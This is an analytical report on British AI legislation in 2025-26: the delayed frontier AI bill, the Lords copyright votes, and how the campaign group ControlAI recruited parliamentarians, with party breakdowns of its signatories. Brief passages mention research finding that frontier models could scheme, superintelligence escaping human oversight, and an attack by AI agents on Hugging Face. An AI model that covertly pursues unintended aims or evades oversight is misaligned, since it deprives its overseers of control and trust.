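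Days after the summit, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The department said AISI would focus on crime and national security, and no longer on "bias or freedom of speech", according to LBC's *Government urged to bring forward AI regulations which put ‘humans at heart’* (2025). Some observers saw this as a retreat from caution. It was one for people worried about biased software's effect on job applicants, but "security" still covers testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The new name did not change AISI's legal powers. AISI also remained part of the department, though Kyle had said the bill would change that.

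### Explanations from unnamed sources

Later in February, anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers had delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest and wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration. City AM attributed the news of the delay to three Labour sources. It added that Peter Mandelson, Britain's ambassador in Washington, had drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment.

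Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* includes conflicting accounts from two of these sources about whether a bill was ready. A senior one said there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". Another said that a bill had been ready before Christmas, but that ministers hesitated to introduce it because it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Both could be right if officials had drafted clauses that ministers had not agreed, though the first source described a policy that nobody had worked out rather than a finished bill that ministers were holding back.

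Several outlets carried the story, but they seem to have drawn on the same Guardian report, so the repetition doesn't make it more reliable.

In March, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, came closer than any other named politician to supporting this explanation. Jackson reported her saying that the committee had asked Vallance about the missing bill and whether its absence was a response to Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of Europe's approach. She was voicing a suspicion and did not claim that Vallance had confirmed it.

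The department neither confirmed nor denied it. A spokesperson said ministers were refining proposals "which will incentivise innovation and investment" and would consult in due course. The statement did not mention Trump, but it is consistent with the view of the source who thought ministers were worried about putting off AI companies.

On 29 April Vallance told parliamentarians that the law would deal with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, and with superintelligence. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, thought this meant that ministers intended the bill for more advanced systems than people had expected. If so, the bill might not have covered the models on sale in 2025, and it is also easier to postpone a law about systems that nobody has built yet.

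### Lord Holmes tries again

Lord Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025, again proposing an AI Authority and rules for AI throughout the economy. The week before, he had published a report on eight people already affected by AI, including a teacher, a jobseeker, a benefit claimant and a transplant patient. Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords* quotes him accusing the government of "siding instead with the US and Big Tech". He told the Press Association that Labour had promised regulation in its manifesto and in the King's Speech, "and since then all has gone quiet".

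Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records a brief first reading. Holmes declared his financial interests in technology, and the House read the bill without debate and ordered it to be printed.

The bill's entry, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025), lists nothing after the first reading and gives no reason. The likeliest explanation is timing, though it can't be the only one. Holmes had introduced his first bill two weeks into a session, and peers debated it four months later. He introduced the second more than seven months into a session, behind other peers' bills, and still had to agree a date with the government whips. But the session lasted until spring 2026, which left him more than a year to find a Friday for a debate. There is no sign that peers or ministers formally blocked the bill, but it never got a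 date and fell when the session ended.

Without a second reading debate, Holmes lost the chance to make a minister say whether Labour still supported "the principles behind the Bill", which its front bench had welcomed in May 2024. He had to rely on questions instead, and on 21 July he asked Vallance about AI legislation, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records.

### How peers fought the government over copyright

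Meanwhile, peers repeatedly defeated the government on a different AI question in votes on the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The government's bill covered matters such as digital identity, NHS data and a map of the country's underground pipes and cables. In December 2024 Kyle complained to the Commons committee that peers had just tabled 230 amendments to it.

Baroness Kidron, the crossbench peer and film director who had backed Holmes's first bill, used it to campaign for writers, musicians and artists whose work AI companies had trained models on without permission. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on copyright and said it preferred to let developers do this unless the owner of a work opted out. Kidron wanted developers to obey British copyright law and disclose which works they had used, because owners can't ask for payment if they don't know a company has copied their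 work.

On 28 January 2025 the Lords backed her by 145 votes to 126, with Conservative, Liberal Democrat and crossbench peers voting against the government. MPs removed her clauses, and she returned in May with a new version that focused on disclosure. Peers defeated the government four more times, on 12 May, 19 May, 2 June and 4 June. The largest margin was 289 to 118, on 19 May. The Commons rejected the demand each time, once because it would involve spending public money.

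Peers gave way on 11 June, and the bill became law eight days later without requiring AI developers to disclose their training data. Kidron's group did win a requirement that ministers publish, within nine months, an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI, covering transparency and licensing among other subjects. Ministers also had to give Parliament a progress statement within six months.

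This was a modest result after five defeats, but supporters of a frontier AI law got less. Ministers had promised them a consultation "shortly" and then "in due course", but had never set a date for it in law.

### What the copyright campaign had

Kidron's first advantage was that she was amending a bill ministers needed. Kyle had told MPs in December that the European Union wanted to see the data legislation passed as part of its review of data transfers with Britain, due in June 2025, so every extra round between the Houses put a favourable review at risk. Supporters of frontier regulation had no such bill. The obvious one to amend was the AI bill, but peers could not try to strengthen it until ministers introduced it. A clause on testing models for dangerous abilities would probably have fallen outside the scope of the data bill.

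She also had an industry behind her. Newspapers, publishers and artists were running the "Make It Fair" campaign, which had the support of the News Media Association and the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, according to Computing. The Daily Mail was leading its own campaign, and Elton John and Paul McCartney joined in. These campaigners could point to a particular song or article and say that a company had taken it, while nobody could yet point to a comparable loss from an untested frontier model. The businesses with the most at stake in a frontier bill were the developers, who were unlikely to campaign for tougher enforcement against themselves.

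Repeated votes kept the dispute in the news. Each defeat in the Lords sent ministers back to the Commons to defend their position, and they improved their offer of reports as the dispute went on. In the same months, campaigners for frontier AI regulation could ask questions and be told that the proposals were still being refined, an answer ministers could repeat indefinitely because no vote followed it.

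Kidron's demand was also easier to draft as a clause. It gave companies a definite instruction to list the works they used, although developers argued about how practical this was. Ministers, by contrast, had given different accounts of what a frontier developer would have to do.

### One larger bill, later

According to Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*, Kyle put off the narrow AI bill in June 2025 in favour of a "comprehensive" one in the next session, probably after May 2026. Following the backlash from artists over copyright, the new bill would cover that issue as well as safety.

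That report needs some caution, since it refers to a "possible" Trump administration months after Trump had taken office. But Mondaq later described peers' frustration that the "comprehensive AI legislation" promised under Starmer had never appeared, so there clearly was such a promise. Kyle publicly attributed the delay to a wish to deal with safety and copyright together. Board Stewardship also linked it to Washington and to fears of deterring investment, but did not attribute those reasons to him.

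Less than a year earlier, Kyle had promised technology companies the opposite kind of bill. There are good reasons to combine the two subjects, because both concern how developers build their models and Parliament may not find time for two AI bills. But the plan delayed the frontier measures over a copyright dispute that had little to do with them. Ministers had until March 2026 to produce their copyright report and would have struggled to settle the copyright clauses before then. Once the bill was introduced, the peers who had just voted with Kidron would have wanted to amend it.

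On 25 June an MP asked when the government would introduce its legislative proposals on AI. Chris Bryant, a junior technology minister, answered that it would do so "as soon as we have" them, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His flippant answer implied that the department had no proposals, although Kyle had explained the bill's two main parts to a select committee nearly seven months earlier.

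Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025 and inherited the promise. In a December LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a Labour supporter of the ControlAI statement blamed "competing priorities" for the delay and urged the party to keep its promise. By then the government had still not introduced a bill or opened the consultation it had planned for the spring.

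## How ControlAI recruited more than 100 parliamentarians, December 2024 to December 2025

While ministers put off their bill, a small campaign group called ControlAI asked MPs and peers, mostly one at a time, to sign a statement about the law Labour had promised. The group started with no contacts in Parliament. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures had signed.

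### Who runs it and who pays

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, it is a nonprofit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of nonprofit that can legally lobby. Its staff brief politicians, draft legislation and produce videos and other publicity about the dangers of AI. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time employees in 2025 and early 2026, and about three of them worked on the British parliamentary campaign.

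Those staffing figures come from an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. They declared this conflict of interest, let ControlAI comment on a draft, and recommended giving ControlAI more money. Nearly all the numbers about the campaign come from this assessment or from ControlAI itself, so they are best read as the campaign's own account.

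ControlAI also has to declare its finances in Germany, where it lobbies. The German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026) lists gifts to ControlAI of between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025. All or nearly all came from one donor, Secure Future Research, which did not tie the money to a particular project. The entry has a Washington address and may cover only the American organisation. The sum would not pay a dozen salaries for a year, so ControlAI almost certainly had other income. Anyone who discounts a technology company's advice because of its financial interests can reasonably ask who funds ControlAI, and the German entry shows only part of that funding.

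### What signatories put their names to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. The first states that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. This is true, because many such people signed a one-sentence warning in 2023 that compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. A cautious MP could accept this paragraph without deciding whether the warning was right.

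In the second paragraph, the signatories give their own views. They credit specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, with boosting "growth, innovation, and public services". They then state that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". This is a strong claim, because "would" allows no exception for a superintelligence that someone had made safe. The text doesn't define superintelligence or mention the general-purpose chatbots of 2025, which were neither specialised nor superintelligent.

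The request is in the third paragraph, which states that Britain can get the benefits and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy, and members of other parties could sign to hold Labour to it.

Signatories did not ask for a regulator, a particular safety test, a penalty or a deadline. The bill Peter Kyle described to MPs in December 2024 would have put the companies' existing safety commitments into law, which would arguably have satisfied the signatories.

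### What ControlAI wants

It would not have satisfied ControlAI, which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Miotti, posting as Andrea in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026), called for national laws banning its development and for international agreements modelled on those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A coalition of countries could enforce them with inspections and sanctions.

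The signatories say superintelligence would compromise national security, yet they ask only for regulation rather than prevention. Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, described the statement as an early stage of the campaign. Its purpose, she explained in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, was to raise awareness and build a coalition. Once parliamentarians understood the problem better, her team talked to them more directly about a prohibition.

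ControlAI can't count a signature on this statement as support for a ban. Some signatories later called for one, but others may have wanted no more than the law in Labour's manifesto. Starting with a modest request was still legitimate, and Miotti was open about the larger aim.

### From a cold email to a signature

lgonza and the co-author list five steps in ControlAI's method: cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action.

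At first García Martínez looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow and reached few people, so ControlAI also wrote to members who had shown no such interest, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She kept following up when nobody replied because she thought success often depended on being at the top of an inbox at the right moment. Some people thanked her for persisting. At the end of meetings, she tried to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

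Briefings lasted about 45 minutes, usually with two ControlAI staff. García Martínez estimated in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, which covers the period up to mid-May 2025, that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Many had used a chatbot for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" MPs typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Several of the people she met said technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. A campaigner who could explain the risks in plain language and answer what parliamentarians called "silly questions" was offering them information they had no time to research themselves.

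García Martínez thought a policy adviser lacked the authority to make the bare claim that AI might cause human extinction, so she first showed parliamentarians the 2023 warning and its signatories. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. After the parliamentarians had read the list, she explained what might have worried these people.

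She explained that developers train AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. They then find it very hard to work out why a system does what it does. As evidence that this could go wrong, she cited experiments in which Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, found that frontier models could scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend.

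She then compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that they are safe before the public uses them. The comparison is sound in principle but weaker in practice, because there was no agreed way to test a frontier model as there is for a bridge. A law requiring proof of safety might therefore act as a ban until better tests existed. That would suit ControlAI, but some of the people it briefed might not expect it.

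She also brought press cuttings and a YouGov poll that ControlAI had helped commission. In it, 79% of respondents supported a British AI regulator and 87% supported making developers prove that their systems were safe before release. However, people who agree with an idea when asked in a poll may not change their vote over it.

ControlAI then asked the parliamentarians to sign. García Martínez treated a signature as better evidence than praise, because politicians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. Signing was also public, and the first few signatories took the biggest risk because no colleagues had signed before them.

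The last two steps were harder to plan. During one briefing, a parliamentarian stopped her and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, she began raising practical next steps earlier in the conversation. A member might write an article or question a minister, and later seek a debate or amend a bill. lgonza and the co-author counted 20 public statements about extinction risk from superintelligence that had resulted from the briefings by May 2026.

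The campaign concentrated on backbenchers. For the period from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author found about one documented meeting between ControlAI and a minister, although ControlAI's staff also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

### How often it worked

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had signed. For the whole campaign up to 5 May 2026, ControlAI reported more than 160 meetings and a success rate of about 48.5%. That rate covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began. It excludes those who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting started.

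The parliamentarians who agreed to a 45-minute talk about AI risk were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the emails. The 48.5% figure therefore probably overstates the share of Parliament that would sign if ControlAI met with every member.

The briefings can't account for the whole list either. Even if all 160 meetings had been with new and uncommitted politicians, a signing rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures. ControlAI had 125 by then, so dozens of people must have signed by some other route.

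Emails from the public directly account for only a few of the parliamentarians ControlAI recruited. ControlAI had a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and its British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-author estimated that the emails alone produced 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. García Martínez thought the emails also helped by making MPs more aware of the issue before a colleague or campaigner raised it, which is plausible but hard to measure.

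Parliamentarians' influence on one another was probably more important. Supporters introduced ControlAI to their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join once they saw people they trusted on the list. Some got involved after hearing supporters speak publicly, without ControlAI having contacted them.

### How quickly the list grew

García Martínez dates the first briefings and requests to sign to September 2024, and ControlAI says systematic briefing began that November. The campaign is usually dated from December 2024, which makes it look slightly faster than it was.

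The first ten or so supporters took the most work to recruit. The total then rose steadily to between 40 and 50, roughly in line with the number of briefings, before introductions from supporters sped up recruitment. The success rate in May 2025 implies that briefings had produced about 25 signatures by then. *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the total had passed 100 by 9 December, so the list had grown by around ten names a month since May.

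ControlAI had more than 110 British supporters by the end of January 2026 and 125 by 5 May, an average of about five new names a month after the December announcement. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the figure at "more than 125". This growth did not match García Martínez's claim in early 2026 that the message was "spreading faster and faster". The most easily persuaded parliamentarians may have signed already, or ControlAI's staff may have been spending more time on amendments and the case for a ban.

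### The announcement in December 2025

ControlAI announced on 9 December that it had passed 100 supporters. It called them the world's first coalition of lawmakers to recognise the threat from superintelligence. lgonza and a co-author later searched several large legislatures for an earlier coalition and found none, but warned that their search was not exhaustive.

The campaign gained some authority on security and technology from its best-known supporters, including Lord Browne of Ladyton (Des Browne), a former Labour defence secretary, and Viscount Camrose, the former Conservative AI minister. The Conservative peer Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park (Zac Goldsmith) also signed. The Guardian covered the announcement and published what García Martínez called "strong public statements" from several supporters.

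Miotti asked for more than the signatories had. He told Friedman (2025), in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, that countries should prohibit developing superintelligence, which he defined as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". He also wanted an international agreement to halt work on it everywhere and to restrict the technologies leading up to it. He added that some experts expected superintelligence within three to five years.

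At least one signatory agreed with him about a ban and, in the article LabourList published that month, proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator. The author had also signed a separate open letter calling for an international prohibition. AISI already had the technical staff, but developers might become more guarded with its testers if it could also take them to court.

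Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who supports the campaign, had different priorities in July 2026. She told Ahmed that success for her would include "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities", as well as guardrails and formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a security threat. She wanted Britain to depend less on American and Chinese models. A more powerful British AI industry is compatible with a campaign to restrain AI companies if the industry stays away from superintelligence, though it isn't an obvious part of one.

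In reply, a spokesperson for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Friedman that "AI is already regulated in the UK" under a range of existing rules. The spokesperson added that the department had been clear that Britain's laws needed to be ready for AI, and said "that position has not changed".

The first part of the spokesperson's reply was true but did not answer the request for new duties on the developers of the most powerful systems. The claim about an unchanged position is harder to accept, because thirteen months earlier Kyle had promised a law within a year, and the reply included neither a bill nor a date.

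### Objections to the campaign's focus

When ControlAI first showed its draft statement to a few MPs and staffers, they told García Martínez, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." She kept the word, partly because the experts had used it and partly because she thought a handful of opinions was too little evidence to change a central message. More than 100 parliamentarians signed, though this doesn't show whether a milder text would have attracted 300 or whether the word made ministers less willing to engage. ControlAI wanted politicians to talk about extinction, so a milder text would have defeated its purpose.

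Some parliamentarians suspected that the heads of AI companies were talking up the danger to attract investors. García Martínez called this "a fair concern", but answered that Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to criticise their companies. This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence that extinction is likely, because sincere people can be wrong about the future.

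Other parliamentarians doubted that a law was necessary or possible. One told García Martínez that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. She would answer such claims by asking whether boards always prevent harm, and in her experience most people quickly saw that they don't. Another objection was that governments could not even get videos of suicides off the internet, so they had little hope of controlling something as powerful as AI. She replied that governments should therefore act before companies release the technology, though this doesn't show that a law would work.

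Marc Andreessen, an American technology investor, disagrees most directly with ControlAI's approach. In a 2023 manifesto, written before this campaign began, he claimed that slowing AI down "will cost lives" by delaying its benefits. Miotti's answer, in Friedman, was that governments could ban superintelligence and restrict the work leading to it while leaving many harmless specialised systems alone. That distinction works for a program that only reads medical scans but is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because improvements that make a model more useful to a medical researcher might also bring it closer to superintelligence. Legislators would have to draw that line in a bill, but the statement's signatories did not have to settle it.

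### A draft bill for Downing Street

On the page with its campaign statement, ControlAI says it prepared a "full draft bill" with the help of parliamentary lawyers and "presented" it to No. 10, the prime minister's office. It gives no date and none of the clauses. It calls the bill "surgical" and says its purpose is to regulate frontier AI systems, which suggests a narrow measure aimed at a few developers, unlike Lord Holmes's bill for the whole economy.

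Giving a bill to No. 10 has no formal effect. It can save officials some drafting, but ministers still have to decide what the law should contain. ControlAI therefore also invited any MP or peer who wanted to champion the bill to get in touch.

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, written with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, is more ambitious. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain and restrict the technologies that lead to it. ControlAI has not made clear whether the bill developed from the text it gave to No. 10. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had signed the statement, introduced the ban in Parliament in 2026, as Pinsent Masons reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

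## Who signed, from which parties, and what a signature meant

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI's campaign had 125 supporters, of whom 93 sat in the Commons or the Lords, in almost equal numbers, according to lgonza and a co-author. The other 32 were members of the devolved legislatures, who have no vote on a Westminster bill. The supporters are often described as more than 100 MPs and peers, but that was wrong both then and in December 2025, when the campaign announced that it had passed 100.

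### The list in May 2026

ControlAI publishes its supporters' names but not their parties. On 16 May 2026 its list had 121 entries for 120 people, because the Labour MP Kim Johnson appeared twice. The table counts MPs under the party they stood for in 2024 and peers under the group they sat with in spring 2026.

| Party or group | MPs | Share of the seats it won in 2024 | Peers | Devolved members | Total |
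|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 6.1% of 411 | 8 | 6 | 39 |
| Conservative | 3 | 2.5% of 121 | 16 | 2 | 21 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 56% of 9 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| Crossbench | – | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| Greens | 4 | all 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | all 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 1.4% of 72 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Alliance | 1 | the only one | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| SDLP | 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
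| Non-affiliated | – | – | 4 | – | 4 |
| Bishops | – | – | 2 | – | 2 |
| People Before Profit | 0 | no seats | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **44** | **6.8% of 650** | **44** | **32** | **120** |

Sixteen of the devolved members were from the Scottish Parliament, nine from the Senedd and seven from the Northern Ireland Assembly. That matches the figure of 32, so the five people missing from the page must all be MPs or peers. ControlAI may have been slow to add them.

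Eight of the 44 peers had also lost their seats before ControlAI's total reached 125. They were hereditary peers, who sat in the Lords because of an inherited title, and a new law ended that right on 29 April 2026. About 85 signatories therefore had a seat at Westminster on 5 May. The House of Lords Library records that on 12 May the government announced life peerages for Viscount Camrose, Viscount Colville, Earl Howe and Lord Ravensdale, but not for the other four, Lords Bethell, Fairfax, Inglewood and Strathcarron. Fairfax was a loss to the campaign, since he had given the fullest warning about extinction in the 2024 debate on the Holmes bill.

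Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May, so by mid-May the page may also have listed some people who had left those legislatures.

### Working out the shares

The 44 MPs made up 6.8% of the Commons. Parallel Parliament's *View information on the Lords currently active in the House of Lords* showed 848 members at the start of May, including hereditary peers, so the signatories made up 5.2% of the Lords. Excluding hereditary peers from both the signatories and the membership lowers that share to about 4.7%.

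lgonza and the co-author give a higher figure, 8.9% "of all parliamentarians". They don't show the sum, but 125 is 8.9% of roughly 1,400, which is about the size of the Commons and the Lords put together. They seem to have counted the devolved signatories without counting the legislatures those people came from. Before the May elections the three legislatures had 279 members between them. Adding those members brings the share down to about 7.4%. Leaving the devolved signatories out, and comparing the 93 with Westminster alone, gives about 6.6%.

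The error affects one of their comparisons. They set the 8.9% beside a pledge that the Palestine Solidarity Campaign organised in 2025, which 6.8% of British councillors signed. ControlAI is comfortably ahead on the published figure and slightly behind on the Westminster one. (The devolved legislatures were better recruiting ground than Parliament was, with around 11% of their members on the list.)

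MPs from five of the smaller parties were far more likely to sign than those from the three largest. The SNP, the Greens, Plaid Cymru, the SDLP and Alliance won 20 seats between them in 2024, and 15 of those MPs signed. Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats won 604 seats, and 29 of those MPs signed. Parties with 3% of the seats therefore supplied a third of the MPs who signed. The list is cross-party, with signatories from eight parties in the Commons alone, but the term can suggest a more even spread than there was.

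The 25 Labour signatories matter most to a Labour government. In 2026 the government had a working majority of more than 160, so roughly 80 Labour MPs would have had to vote with a united opposition to defeat it. Even if all 25 had been willing to rebel over AI, and nothing suggests they were, the campaign would have had less than a third of the rebels it needed.

### Former ministers, crossbenchers and rebels

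ControlAI lists six supporters at the top of its page. Four are former ministers: Camrose, Lord Browne, the former Conservative culture secretary Sir John Whittingdale, and Anneliese Dodds, who was in Starmer's government until she resigned in February 2025. The other two are the crossbencher Baroness Kidron and Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP for Ceredigion Preseli.

Other signatories further down the list also have experience of government. Baroness Evans of Bowes Park led the Lords for the Conservatives, Baroness Foster was First Minister of Northern Ireland, and Lord Butler of Brockwell ran the civil service. Their support helps the campaign answer the charge that it is a fringe cause. But former ministers can say things that serving ministers can't. Camrose, for example, argued against legislating while he was in office.

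The Conservatives supplied more peers than any other group, 16 of the 44, but only three MPs. Parallel Parliament lists 281 Conservative peers, so nearly 6% signed, more than twice the rate among the party's MPs. This may be partly because peers have no seats to defend and many have no hope of promotion. The three MPs don't seem to be seeking a first job in government either. Whittingdale and Sir Desmond Swayne are both former ministers, and Bob Blackman chairs the 1922 Committee, which represents Conservative backbenchers.

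Labour had suspended four of the 25 at some point since the election for voting against the government: John McDonnell, Rachael Maskell, Brian Leishman and Neil Duncan-Jordan. Such MPs are useful to a campaign because they have shown they will defy the whips, but ministers are used to ignoring them. Dodds probably had more influence inside the party.

The ten crossbenchers have no party whip. They include the paediatrician Baroness Cass, the journalist Baroness Boycott and the composer Lord Berkeley of Knighton.

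Some signatories also held positions from which they could influence AI policy. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) records an evidence session in October 2025 with ten members present. Four of them are on ControlAI's list: Lord Alton, who chaired it, and the MPs Alex Sobel, Afzal Khan and Swayne. Four people out of ten can do more on a committee examining AI regulation than four out of 650 can in a Commons division, but the attendance list doesn't show what any of them argued for inside the committee.

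### Different reasons for the same signature

Five of the signatories (Fairfax, Kidron, Clement-Jones, Kirkhope and Camrose) had already expressed different views on AI law in the March 2024 debate on the Holmes bill.

All five could sign ControlAI's statement because it leaves the details of the law open. Even Camrose didn't have to change his position much, since his objection to a law on frontier models had been about its timing.

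Baroness Berger backed the campaign partly because she wanted more investment in British AI. She also told Ahmed that the world faced "a far more existential risk" from companies racing towards superintelligence. She accepted that global regulation would be difficult but thought it had to be the aim. She was astonished at how far she had to scroll through the news to find reports of that month's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

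A minister could partly satisfy Berger by giving public money to British AI companies, but that would not satisfy signatories such as Sobel who wanted a ban. The coalition was broad partly because its members had not yet had to choose between funding and a ban.

Most signatories have said little publicly to explain their views. Twenty public statements followed the briefings, and even if each came from a different person, fewer than one in six signatories had made one.

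### Who isn't on it

No minister in the Starmer government is on the May list, so nobody on it could put a bill on the government's timetable. Ministers have to defend government policy in public and don't normally sign outside campaigns about it, even campaigns that quote their own manifesto. The list does include Naomi Long, the Alliance leader, who became Northern Ireland's justice minister again in 2024, but her department has no say over frontier AI.

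The larger opposition parties gave little support in the Commons. Neither Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, nor Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, signed, and Wera Hobhouse was the only Liberal Democrat MP who did. In the Lords, the signatories included Camrose, who spoke for the Conservatives on technology after the 2024 election, and Clement-Jones, who did the same for the Liberal Democrats. Senior MPs from the smaller parties were much keener, and those who signed included Liz Saville Roberts, who leads Plaid's MPs, Claire Hanna, the leader of the SDLP, and Kirsty Blackman, the SNP's chief whip.

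Reform UK had no names on the list. Nor did the Democratic Unionists or Sinn Féin, in the Commons or in the Northern Ireland Assembly, where they are the two biggest parties. (Foster, a former Democratic Unionist leader, now sits in the Lords without a party.) Sinn Féin's seven MPs don't take their seats at Westminster, so their absence doesn't weaken the campaign there. Reform's absence could matter more if the party grows, because it would find it easier to repeal a law it had never supported.

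Not signing is poor evidence of opposition. Lord Holmes didn't sign, but he had twice introduced his own AI bill and wanted a different kind of law. Chi Onwurah didn't sign either, but as chair of the Commons science committee she had pressed ministers about their missing bill, and committee chairs often prefer not to attach themselves to one campaign. Some others may never have opened ControlAI's email. The list is better read as a minimum count of the parliamentarians who supported a frontier AI law.

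### What it cost to sign

A member signs by sending ControlAI a short email agreeing to have their "name and face appear" on the campaign's page. The statement doesn't mention any bill, so a signatory can oppose any particular AI bill without breaking a promise.

Signing mostly puts a member's reputation at risk. Signatories put their names to a statement about human extinction, which a colleague or a local newspaper can mock. Constituents can ask what the MP has done about it since. Signing also gives ControlAI a reason to come back and ask for more, as it did with the September 2026 letter backing a ban on superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers signed that letter, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

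lgonza and the co-author rate the commitment as "high" in their table of campaigns. That looks generous. They describe the high end of their scale as publicly backing specific legislation, at some risk to a member's career, and the statement backs no specific legislation. They are right that it asks for more than joining a parliamentary group with broad aims does, but by the time a hundred colleagues had signed, the risk was small.

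The signatories' response when ControlAI asked for more is a better test of what a signature meant. In March 2026 Sobel put forward an amendment to the cyber security bill that would have let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it, including McDonnell and Swayne. Even if all 11 had signed the statement, they were only a quarter of the 44 MPs on the list. Many of the others may have agreed with the amendment, or not heard about it in time, but the campaign couldn't assume that a signatory would co-sponsor an amendment.

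### Zero Hour and the Big Ask

ControlAI's supporters argue that it recruited politicians about as fast as any comparable British campaign. They compared it with eight others. The most similar is Zero Hour, a small organisation that has asked parliamentarians since 2020 to back a Climate and Nature Bill. After about five and a half years it had the support of 246 of them (192 MPs and 54 peers), or about 45 a year. ControlAI's supporters put its rate at 94 a year, roughly double.

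All of Zero Hour's 246 were at Westminster, however. Without the 32 devolved members, ControlAI's rate drops to about 70 a year. Counting only MPs, ControlAI signed up around 46 in the sixteen months that its supporters count, or about 35 a year, roughly the same rate as Zero Hour. Counting from September 2024, the date García Martínez gives for the first requests to sign, ControlAI was slower.

ControlAI's advantage was in the Lords, where it recruited nearly as many peers in sixteen months as Zero Hour had in more than five years. The difference in their methods probably explains this. Zero Hour relies on constituents, 75,523 of whom had registered as supporters, and peers don't have constituents. ControlAI briefs parliamentarians privately, which works just as well on a peer as on an MP, and perhaps better if the peer has no staff to do the reading.

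The comparison is unfair to ControlAI in one respect. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency, so its MPs were joining an argument that was largely settled. Hardly any politicians anywhere had signed a warning about extinction from AI before ControlAI began asking them to. But Zero Hour asked for more, because its supporters endorse an actual bill. That bill still hadn't become law, even though more than four times as many MPs backed it as backed ControlAI's campaign.

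The People's Pledge campaign was faster than either, signing up 87 MPs in about a year from March 2011 to demand a referendum on leaving the European Union. lgonza and the co-author place ControlAI "in the same range", but this again compares a total that includes peers and devolved members with one that includes only MPs. The People's Pledge also had a much easier start. Polls already showed that 61% of the public favoured a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days.

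ControlAI would most like to match the Big Ask, a campaign that the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005 for a law committing Britain to cut its emissions. The campaign got 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, to sign an early day motion, a type of motion that serves mainly to collect MPs' signatures and that the House hardly ever debates. The government announced a Climate Change Bill in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the launch, and the bill became law in November 2008.

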